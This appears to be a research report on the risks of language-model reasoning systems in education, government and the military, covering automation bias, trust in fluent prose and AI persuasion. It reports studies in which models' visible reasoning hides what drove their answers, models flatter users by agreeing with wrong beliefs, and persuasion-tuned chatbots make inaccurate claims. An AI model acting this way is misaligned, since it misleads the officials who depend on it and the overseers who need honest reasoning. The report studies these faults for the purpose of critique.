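# Risks of deploying human-like reasoning systems in education, public policy and military decision-making

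## What these systems are and the roles they now hold

For many years, automated advice in schools, government offices and military headquarters came from narrow tools, such as a formula that scored benefit claims for fraud risk or a program that picked out vehicles in aerial photographs. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, these institutions have also used systems that converse in ordinary language, give reasons for their answers, and can handle tasks as different as lesson plans, ministerial briefings and logistics schedules. Their answers can be wrong, and the people who receive them often have little besides the wording to judge them by. The harm a wrong answer does then depends largely on how much of the decision is left to the system and whether anyone checks the answer.

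### Language models and the appearance of reasoning

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that produces fluent answers, explanations and plans on request. Software first splits the text so far into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model then calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next, written P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). The software picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again. A page of prose takes several hundred rounds.

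Developers set the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, by having it predict text from an enormous collection and adjusting the numbers after each poor prediction. The resulting model continues documents well but is an unreliable assistant, so developers then train it on examples of helpful replies and on ratings of its answers. For problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, they also reward correct attempts. Many products then connect the model to documents, search engines or other software. Developers call it an agent when it can carry out a series of steps with those tools without a new instruction for each.

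In this report, a human-like reasoning system is a language model, or a product built on one, that presents its answers as reasoned judgement in ordinary language. These systems seem human partly because they can hold a conversation. The software feeds the earlier exchange back into the model at every turn, so the reply to a follow-up question fits what went before. Training has also led them to write in the first person, using phrases a careful colleague might use, such as "I considered two options". Many recent systems also show visible reasoning, which is step-by-step text presented as the route to an answer. Writing out intermediate steps helps a model with hard problems because each new token depends on those already written, but the displayed text may differ from the process that produced the answer.

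Official language strengthens the impression of human-like reasoning. When the Pentagon added two more commercial models to its staff platform in August 2026, its releases advertised "deep-thinking inference" and "adaptive reasoning modes", according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Secretary Pete Hegseth had already told the workforce that AI "should be your teammate". President Trump has since told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the Pentagon has renamed its AI office the Superintelligence Office without changing its mission, according to UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*.

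A scoring formula multiplies a few recorded facts by fixed weights and adds them up, so it doesn't seem to reason like a person. An invented formula for pupils at risk of dropping out might give two points for each failed course and one for every five days of absence. A pupil with three failed courses and ten days' absence would always score eight, and anyone who has the weights can redo the sum. An image classifier is harder to inspect. It takes in pixels and produces a label and a number, such as "truck, 0.91". But this output is simple enough that a tester can run the classifier on ten thousand labelled photographs and count the mistakes.

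Errors are much harder to count in a language model than in a classifier, because there is no fixed list of possible outputs and the same question can bring different answers on different days. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe a similar problem in military testing. A single round of tests could serve for years when the Pentagon's systems did one task and stayed fixed, but generative models do many tasks and change constantly. One product can contain both a classifier and a language model. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, describes its Maven Smart System as a platform for detecting objects in sensor data, yet by 2026 US commanders were also using a language model, Anthropic's Claude, through it. Evidence about how people treat a classifier's label may therefore not apply to how they treat a language model's written argument, even on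 the same screen.

### Four roles, from summary to decision

Most of these products are decision-support systems, which analyse, rank or recommend while a person formally makes the decision. They vary widely in how much they influence that decision.

In their most limited role, these systems find and summarise information. Nearly half of American teenagers have used chatbots for research, according to a Pew survey described in *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (The New York Times, 2026). *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (Bowie, 2026) reports that British probation officers have a transcription tool called Justice Transcribe, which summarised more than 150,000 meetings between October 2025 and February 2026. A US military team built an agent that prepares spot reports, which are short notices to a headquarters about an event on the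 ground. Even in this role a system has some influence, because readers seldom ask about facts that a summary leaves out.

Some systems go further and recommend what to do. A teacher who asks a chatbot for a lesson plan receives a recommendation about what to teach and in what order. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has experimented with tools to complement the support work coaches give in jobcentres. US Army recruiters can ask Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot that draws on approved Army guidance, which waiver an applicant needs and how to process it, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The recruiter still sees the applicant in person and can notice if the advice does not fit.

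Ranking and filtering take some of that chance away, because the output determines which cases a person looks at first, or at all. Schools use software in this role to flag essays as probably machine-written, though it is usually a classifier and not a conversational system. The Department for Work and Pensions has Whitemail, which scans thousands of incoming letters and flags people who may be at risk of harm. A senior official who spoke to Bowie under a changed name argues that a false alarm does little harm and that catching someone in crisis matters a great deal. That is a fair defence of the flags, but it doesn't cover what happens to a desperate letter that the tool misses. In defence, US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets in its 2026 campaign against Iran.

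Systems that decide, meaning that their output takes effect before any person has reviewed it, are the least common. In schools they usually make small decisions, as when a practice program marks a pupil's answer and chooses the next exercise. None of the British government tools that Bowie describes decides an individual's case. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, warns that government must be able to explain how and why it reached a decision, which generative AI makes much harder to guarantee. The US Army's cyber command is closer to allowing such systems. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, described in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) how staff go through their agents' work task by task and ask whether each one is "still something a human should check". For now, Eubank said, all of it has a human in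 the loop, meaning that a person must approve an automated recommendation before it takes effect.

These are the systems' formal roles. If an official approves every recommendation without reading it, a system meant only to recommend is in effect making the decisions, although no organisation chart will show this.

### How far deployment has gone

Rapid growth in AI use among American schoolteachers may be over. Education Week's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 590 teachers in which 62% said they were using AI tools in their classrooms, compared with 61% in 2025 and 34% in 2023. But the research organisation RAND found that use of AI for mathematics teaching rose from 45% to 74% between 2025 and 2026. According to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026), the Center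 for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, put overall teacher use at 85% in the 2024–25 school year and found that only about half of teachers had received any training or information from their school. Much of the variation between surveys probably comes from differences in the questions, since having used AI at some point in the year is a broader measure than using it in class.

The best international figures are older. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that 37% of lower secondary teachers used AI for their job in 2024 (OECD, 2026). In Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, about three-quarters did (OECD, 2025).

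Students' use of AI for homework is still growing. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports a RAND survey of about 1,800 Americans aged 12 to 18. The share using AI for homework rose from 40% in May 2025 to 49% a year later, according to EdexLive's *AI use among school students rises, but higher-income families are pulling ahead*. An income gap also opened that year. Use rose from 39% to 57% among teenagers in families earning $150,000 or more, but only from 39% to 43% in those earning under $50,000 (RAND, *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More*, 2026). An earlier RAND survey found a higher overall share, 62%, in December 2025, but it included college students (MeriTalk SLG, *AI Use for Homework Jumps, Schools Urged to Clarify Rules*, 2026). In September 2026, the Los Angeles and New York City school systems both said they were curbing student use of AI while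 they work out how to proceed.

The fullest evidence here on civil services is British, and it shows that many civil servants use AI, but mostly for general tasks. Otto and Donaghy (2026), in *Adopt, Innovate, Transform*, surveyed 2,067 members of the FDA, a union for public-service managers and professionals, in August and September 2025. Some 63% had used AI personally. Among those who had encountered it at work, three-quarters mentioned processing documents and information, 55% mentioned help with writing, and only a quarter named specialised operational uses. The sample leans towards senior grades, and more junior staff were less likely to use AI, so the share of users across the whole service may well have been lower. Departments can choose between commercial assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot and a government toolkit nicknamed Humphrey, which handles consultation responses, transcription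 and document analysis. Official counts also miss some use, because many civil servants reportedly use ChatGPT on their own phones. France has gone further towards having its own system, Albert, which it has integrated with public-sector IT.

The largest single deployment is GenAI.mil, a secure platform that the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened in December 2025 to give its staff access to commercial language models. It began with Google's Gemini and passed a million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. DefenseScoop reported that versions of ChatGPT and Grok followed in August 2026, while a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic kept Claude off the platform. By September, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and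 about half a million were using it nearly every day, according to a senior official quoted in Harper's (2026) *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. Roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI at the start of Trump's second term. A day after the senior official's remarks, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, spoke of up to two million users a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The 1.7 million figure is safer, because the number of weekly users can hardly exceed the number of people who have ever logged in.

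Most of this use is for office work. The department describes its version of ChatGPT as a tool for document-heavy unclassified tasks. By June, officials were boasting of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). The number of users is therefore a poor guide to how many military decisions now depend on a model's output.

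The Department of War (2026) explicitly intends to go further, though. In its strategy memorandum of 9 January, Hegseth directed the armed forces to become "AI-first" and set up seven "pace-setting projects". One is GenAI.mil. Another, Agent Network, is to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth wants the newest models in service within 30 days of public release, ties future funding largely to measures of usage and mission impact, and lets a board waive requirements that are not set in statute. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

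Delivery has been slower. The department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of the seven projects, Kane and Chaudhry write. Oversight has also lagged. The division in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, congressional auditors found, and 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan remained incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

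### What deployers hope to gain

Institutions have sensible reasons for using these systems. The main one is speed, and the gain is sometimes large. The team that built the spot-report agent says the agent cut a 20-minute process to 90 seconds, and that another of its agents cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. In England, secondary science teachers spent 31% less time planning lessons and resources with generative AI, according to OECD evidence cited in Careers News' *Generative AI and Schools requirements*. Speed appeals even more to commanders, who must combine a great deal of information quickly to make life-and-death decisions, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes.

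Scale matters most where staff could never do the work by hand, as with Whitemail's letters. Otto and Donaghy cite an estimate that saving one minute on each complex government transaction would free about 1,200 person-years of work annually. It is unclear whether AI delivers such savings in practice, since only about 26% of British civil servants say it currently saves them more than an hour a week.

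The argument that these systems can make up for scarce expertise seems to deserve the most weight, because a measured result supports it. In the same OECD evidence, when tutors with little experience had AI support, their students' pass rates rose by nine percentage points, while more experienced tutors gained less. Staff Sgt. Star applies a similar idea by giving new recruiters answers that would otherwise take up a senior colleague's time.

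Consistency is the weakest of the usual arguments for using these systems when the system is a language model. A formula treats identical cases identically, but even a chatbot tied to one approved set of documents can change its wording, and sometimes its substance, when the question is rephrased or the model is updated. Such a chatbot may well still give steadier guidance than a dozen busy supervisors.

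### Following advice and refusing it

These gains depend on people using the advice well. One failure identified in research on automated advice is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system raised no alert, as when someone types "form" for "from" and sends the letter because the spell-checker underlined nothing. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a driver follows the satnav past a no-entry sign into a one-way street.

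Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice even when it is better than the alternative. A walker who once got soaked after a weather app forecast sunshine may go back to judging by the sky, even though the app is still right more often.

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance avoids both. For example, a driver takes the satnav's detour around a traffic jam but stops when the detour leads to a flooded road. Appropriate reliance is different from moderate trust, because someone who accepts nine recommendations in ten may be doing very well or very badly, depending on which one they reject. To measure reliance, researchers therefore have to know which advice was correct.

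The same deployment can lead to both excessive trust and distrust. Kane and Chaudhry expect military operators to defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. They also expect operators to learn to distrust a model and work around it if it is rushed into service before anyone has identified how it fails.

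## Why fluent reasoning is taken for understanding

Kane and Chaudhry worry that military operators will defer to articulate recommendations. People habitually take a good explanation as a sign of understanding, and this usually serves them well. When a new deputy explains a timetable clash to a head teacher, the head notices whether the account is coherent and whether the deputy can say why one fix is better than another. If so, the head assumes the deputy understands the problem and checks less. Readers of a language model's answer often make the same inference from similar signs.

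### From good prose to presumed competence

The signs that people take for understanding include fluent sentences, a confident tone, length, an explanation and a first-person voice that appears to weigh alternatives. In people, these signs tend to accompany competence, because it is hard to explain a subject well without knowing it. The listener concludes that the speaker understands the case, and then extends that conclusion to parts of the answer they cannot judge. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this inference works because human abilities occur together. Someone who can explain how a machine works can usually also find the fault when it stops.

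Terence Tao of UCLA says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, "but AI has broken that signal."

Experiments have identified some of the cues that lead people to trust AI answers. Research reviewed in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found that citations can raise trust even when the cited source gives the answer little support. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers while they could consult the source document. Adding an AI-written explanation made them trust the AI more and accept more of its answers, even though they trusted the explanation no more than the document.

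*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of confident wording and explanation length separately. The 301 American participants, most without expertise in the subjects, read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each was correct. Some explanations began "I am sure" and others "I am not sure", and some ran to about 100 words while others gave no reasons for the answer. Participants sensibly gave lower estimates when the wording was doubtful. But they also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, even though the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

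The finding is based on the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Participants who read ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while confidence scores calculated from the model's own token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers might be wrong that the explanations left out. The gap narrowed when the researchers selected explanations whose wording happened to match the model's score.

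These models are old, but newer models' internal signals of error are not much more accurate. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the usual range as 0.70 to 0.85 for realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% would mean discarding more than half of the correct answers. More honest wording would therefore help readers, but many wrong answers would still sound confident.

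### Uneven competence behind an even style

A language model can have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in a person. Queloz and Beckmann draw on interpretability research, which traces the internal parts of a model that produce a given output. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the total at about 92 and another computes the last digit, 5. The model gets 95 only by combining the two. It reaches many of its answers through similar mixtures of sound mechanisms and crude shortcuts.

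The same research includes a more reassuring case. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, headache and high blood pressure, and had it name one further symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances, which a doctor would ask about if they suspected preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't name the disease, but an internal pattern representing it had become active. When the researchers suppressed that pattern, the leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts. So the original answer depended on something like a diagnosis. This is good evidence about that kind of case, but it provides little evidence of how well the model understands, say, kidney disease.

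A reader cannot tell from the prose which sort of mechanism produced it. A high test score isn't enough to tell either, as Queloz and Beckmann point out, because a doctor is most likely to consult the system about an unusual patient, and it is unclear which past cases resemble that one. A housing officer has the same difficulty, since a faultless summary of the eligibility rules is weak evidence that the system will apply them correctly to a tenant with an unusual history.

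### Visible reasoning and what drove the answer

Inspecting a system's visible reasoning can help a reader distinguish fluency from understanding only if the steps are faithful, meaning that they show what actually influenced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' visible reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then repeated it with a hint pointing to a particular option. If the model switched to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer.

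Young then ran a larger version on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Across 10,276 switches, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second scoring method gave an overall rate of 82.6% on the same responses. It would be unwise to quote any of these numbers as a measure of how faithful AI reasoning is in general.

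How often the reasoning acknowledged a hint depended on the type of hint. It did so in 79.4% of switches when the hint was an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was a Stanford professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was a claim that the model had already chosen that option in an earlier conversation. The last two are much closer to the hints a model would receive in ordinary office work. An official who mentions that the chief economist favours option B may get a case for option B that never refers to the chief economist.

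Many users see even less of the reasoning than Young's scorers did. A rough keyword count found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text.

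Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on standard test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length did better, though not perfectly.

Some visible reasoning does reflect a model's internal progress towards an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small program, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity at each point in the text. On fairly easy, mostly recall-based questions, the probe could often predict the answer near the start, though the text continued as if the matter were open. Stopping early cut the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On graduate-level science questions,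 DeepSeek-R1's internal answer and written reasoning developed together, and stopping early cut the text by only 30%. Phrases that signal a change of mind appeared almost only in responses where the model's internal confidence had shifted considerably. Routine questions about a rule or procedure probably resemble the easy set, so the reasoning that most office users see may be the least informative kind.

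Readers are also poor judges of which text shows how a model actually reached its answer. Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw the model's actual reasoning, and another saw an argument for the answer that a different model had written afterwards. When asked whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, people said yes for 83.0% of the arguments written afterwards but only 56.5% of the actual reasoning.

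The same study gives weaker support to its main claim, that visible reasoning makes people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is correct. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 60.4% with no explanation to 75.0% with the reasoning, while acceptance of wrong answers barely changed, from 54.2% to 54.0%. Both results are uncertain because each group had only 25 people.

### A fact the system does not have

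Even faithful reasoning from a competent system can mislead someone who knows something the system doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) studied this situation experimentally in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. They recruited 752 people online to act as hiring managers, with advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience, and participants inferred the hiring standard from ten past decisions. Participants chose first on their own and again after seeing the AI's recommendation, and earned 7.5 cents for each correct choice.

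In the first 20 rounds, the participants and the AI had the same two scores, for experience and education. In the next 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, as if they had met the candidate in person. The AI never had this score, and the researchers told participants so. Fit mattered most in the logistic formula that set the correct outcomes. Each extra point for fit multiplied the odds of hiring by about 4.5, compared with 3.3 for experience and 2.7 for education.

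One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, a second saw a paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three lines of argument for the same recommendation.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, person also knows fit | Accuracy gained from knowing fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
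| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups used the extra score well, but those who saw reasoning departed from the AI's advice less than they should have. They agreed with the AI about four percentage points more often than those who saw none, and gained two to three points less accuracy from the score, which they knew the AI lacked. Everyone had committed to a choice before seeing the advice, so the effect cannot be explained simply by people hearing from the AI before making up their minds.

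The amount of reasoning made no difference to agreement, which seems to conflict with the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that longer explanations raise confidence. But in both experiments, giving some reasons had more effect than giving none. Shortening the reasoning on the screen would therefore probably not help institutions.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the exact figures. Chen and colleagues had a model condense Gemini's raw reasoning into first-person prose that reads as if the decision were still open, and for the longer version they requested three reasons supporting the result. This made the reasoning tidier and perhaps more persuasive than the original, though closer to what commercial products display. Participants who saw the reasoning may also have gained less accuracy partly because they started out better. It had modestly improved their decisions in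 the first phase, when the AI had the same information as they did. Real hiring also has no formula behind it. Experienced managers might hold on to their own knowledge more firmly, or defer more readily to an argument in their own professional jargon.

Still, much public work resembles this set-up. A caseworker may have met the claimant, and a teacher may know that a pupil's parents are separating. If the system gives a coherent account of the case without that knowledge, they can easily forget how much it should change the conclusion.

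### The dispute about understanding

The field "remains deeply divided" over whether these systems understand anything, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The sceptical case goes back to the symbol-grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese will find every symbol defined by other symbols. On this view, symbols gain meaning only if they connect at some point to perception or interaction with the world, so a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning however large it grows. Yet language models can infer a good deal that a text leaves unsaid, for example that a colleague praised only for punctuality may not be held in high regard.

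Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, base their scepticism on how models behave. They cite a comparison in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when evidence was limited, people tended to withhold judgement while the models tended to stay confident. They argue that quite different processes can produce the same output.

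On the other side, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks (two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist) argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current systems already have general intelligence "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They want to judge machines by the kind of evidence that people accept from one another. Their scale, as described by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, rises from ordinary conversation through expert problem-solving to revolutionary scientific discovery. They held that the best models had reached the first two levels, and noted that few humans reach the third.

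Mathematical results this year have since strengthened their case. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) recounts how a system trained to continue text overturned an eighty-year-old conjecture. In September, OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. The proof is roughly 250,000 pages long, so human mathematicians will need a while to check that it is correct, according to Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"*. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who works at OpenAI, complained in Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* that the quarrel over credit for Navier–Stokes was overshadowing the achievement.

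Some sceptical arguments do not fit the later results well. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote early in the year that language models struggle with long-horizon reasoning and that the Erdős problems they had solved might be more obscure than deep. In January, according to The Star's *Does AI create new ideas, or just repeat old ones?* (2026), Tao compared AI to a clever student who has memorised everything for the test and "can fake actual understanding".

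*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) treats the Navier–Stokes proof as an extension of a human research programme. It also discusses a proposed test in which a system must settle a deep conjecture without access to existing theory. The system is expected to fail, but human mathematicians don't start from nothing either, so failure would not show that it lacks something they have. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that even a certified answer is not a solution until mathematicians have an intelligible proof they can use. This is a serious point about what people understand, but it leaves open what the system understands.

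Queloz and Beckmann would attribute understanding to a model when an internal procedure mirrors the structure of the subject, activates reliably and controls the output. On this account, understanding comes in degrees and has to be established separately for each kind of task. This seems the best available account for deciding whether to trust an answer, although current methods can trace only parts of the largest models.

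### Whether the risk depends on the answer

Even if the sceptics are wrong, and people are sometimes correct to infer understanding from fluent prose, much of the danger remains. In the hiring experiment, the AI did not have the score for personality fit, and understanding hiring well would not have supplied it. A brilliant human consultant who has never met the client has the same weakness. A system that understands a subject may also display reasoning that leaves out the factor that decided its answer.

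The mathematical results don't remove this danger, because much of the confidence in them comes from checking. Software such as Lean checks each step of a formal proof, so mathematicians can accept a theorem without deciding whether the system understood it. Tao told Live Science that requiring systems to write their proofs in this form would in principle solve most of the problem of convincing but wrong proofs. No equivalent software can check a recommendation to refuse a benefit claim or a judgement about what an enemy commander intends.

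In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) seem to prove that the problem is permanent. They define an accurate system as one that never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and a trusted system as one that people assume to be accurate. Their proof uses a program built to run forever if the system declares that it will stop, and to stop otherwise. An accurate system can never make that declaration, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts the system can prove this, but the system cannot say it, and so it falls short of human reasoning. The proof is sound on its definitions, but it depends on self-referential cases that no school or ministry will meet. Its practical value is in distinguishing whether a system is accurate from whether its users assume it is.

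The risk remains whichever answer is correct, but it is smaller if the system has sound procedures. Such a system will be wrong less often, so the same misplaced confidence will do less damage. Queloz and Beckmann are right that the question matters in practice for a doctor or a judge.

People can also rely on AI when they know its weaknesses. In interviews reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students described AI as shallow, prone to inventing things and bad at mathematics, but used it anyway. One said that there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning. Telling that student that the system does not really understand mathematics would probably have little effect on their use of it.

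## How conversation with an AI system changes a decision-maker's mind

People who know an AI system's weaknesses can still change their minds while talking to it. A series of facts in favour of road pricing may persuade a minister who opposes it. If the minister already supports the scheme, the system may respond that it is well thought out, and the minister may stop looking for problems. The likely cause in the second case is sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Persuasion and sycophancy need separate evidence, because a chatbot instructed to win an argument behaves differently from one that tends to agree with its user.

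### What makes a chatbot's argument persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest study of AI persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points.

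Larger models persuaded better, but later training mattered more. A tenfold increase in the computing used to build a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in later training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also built a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will shift the reader's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an earlier GPT-4o, and a group with little money could use it too.

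The model's instructions also affected how far it moved opinion. Telling it to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values moved opinion by less than 8.3 points. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Many of the extra claims were wrong. The researchers used a model with web search to rate 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate overall, but for the March 2025 GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers instructed it to use facts and evidence. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with an average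 of 16%.

When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. The errors look more like a by-product of asking for many facts than a source of persuasion. Removing them would not make the argument fair, since accurate claims "can still mislead by omission" (comment in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026).

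Newer models can be more persuasive than human experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared them with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, but the AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

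Participants were bad at noticing a persuader's errors. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false. An official who finds an AI's case impressive should therefore not treat their own lack of suspicion as evidence that the facts are right.

### Personal data, lasting effects and the correction of mistakes

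An institution probably has more to fear from how a chatbot was trained and instructed than from what it knows about the staff. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) lends some support to the common fear that a chatbot will persuade by exploiting what it knows about its user. In online debates among 820 people, GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.7% compared with a human debater, with a plausible range of 26% to 161%. Without that information the increase was 21.3%, which could have been chance. The 2025 *Science* experiments deserve more weight. They tested three ways of personalising arguments on a far larger sample, and the average gain was only 0.4 points.

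Researchers disagree about whether conversation adds much to persuasion. In the *Science* experiments, talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. But Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion*, describes a study in which neither conversation nor tailoring was more persuasive than a single basic argument. The written message in the *Science* experiments still moved opinion by 6.1 points on its own, so a document drafted by a model can persuade someone who never uses the chatbot.

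Persuasion can also correct mistakes. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed that dialogues with an AI could reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction was still present two months later. A later study led by Costello found that language models can also talk people into such beliefs. An official who is wrong about what a policy costs may well be better off if a chatbot changes their mind, provided that the chatbot's figures are right.

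Most of the effect fades. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants in the *Science* experiments retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift. When Hackenburg and colleagues retested participants in their 2026 attitude experiments after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring for a policy that takes a year to settle, but not for a decision made the same afternoon. It also may not hold for people who consult the same system every week, since nobody in the study had done so.

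### Why systems learn to agree

Developers train models partly on how people rate the models' answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Suppose a manager writes that a new rota will save money, and a model produces one reply that praises the idea and another that points out a flaw. If raters choose the praise only slightly more often, training will still make agreement more likely. Over many thousands of comparisons, the model develops a general tendency to agree, even if nobody intends it.

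Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, suggest that sycophancy may also have other causes. A model may treat a request for help with an idea as a request for support, or continue the user's account because a consistent continuation is the most probable text. They cite tests by Wang and colleagues in which users stated a wrong answer as their own belief. Models from seven families agreed with the wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average.

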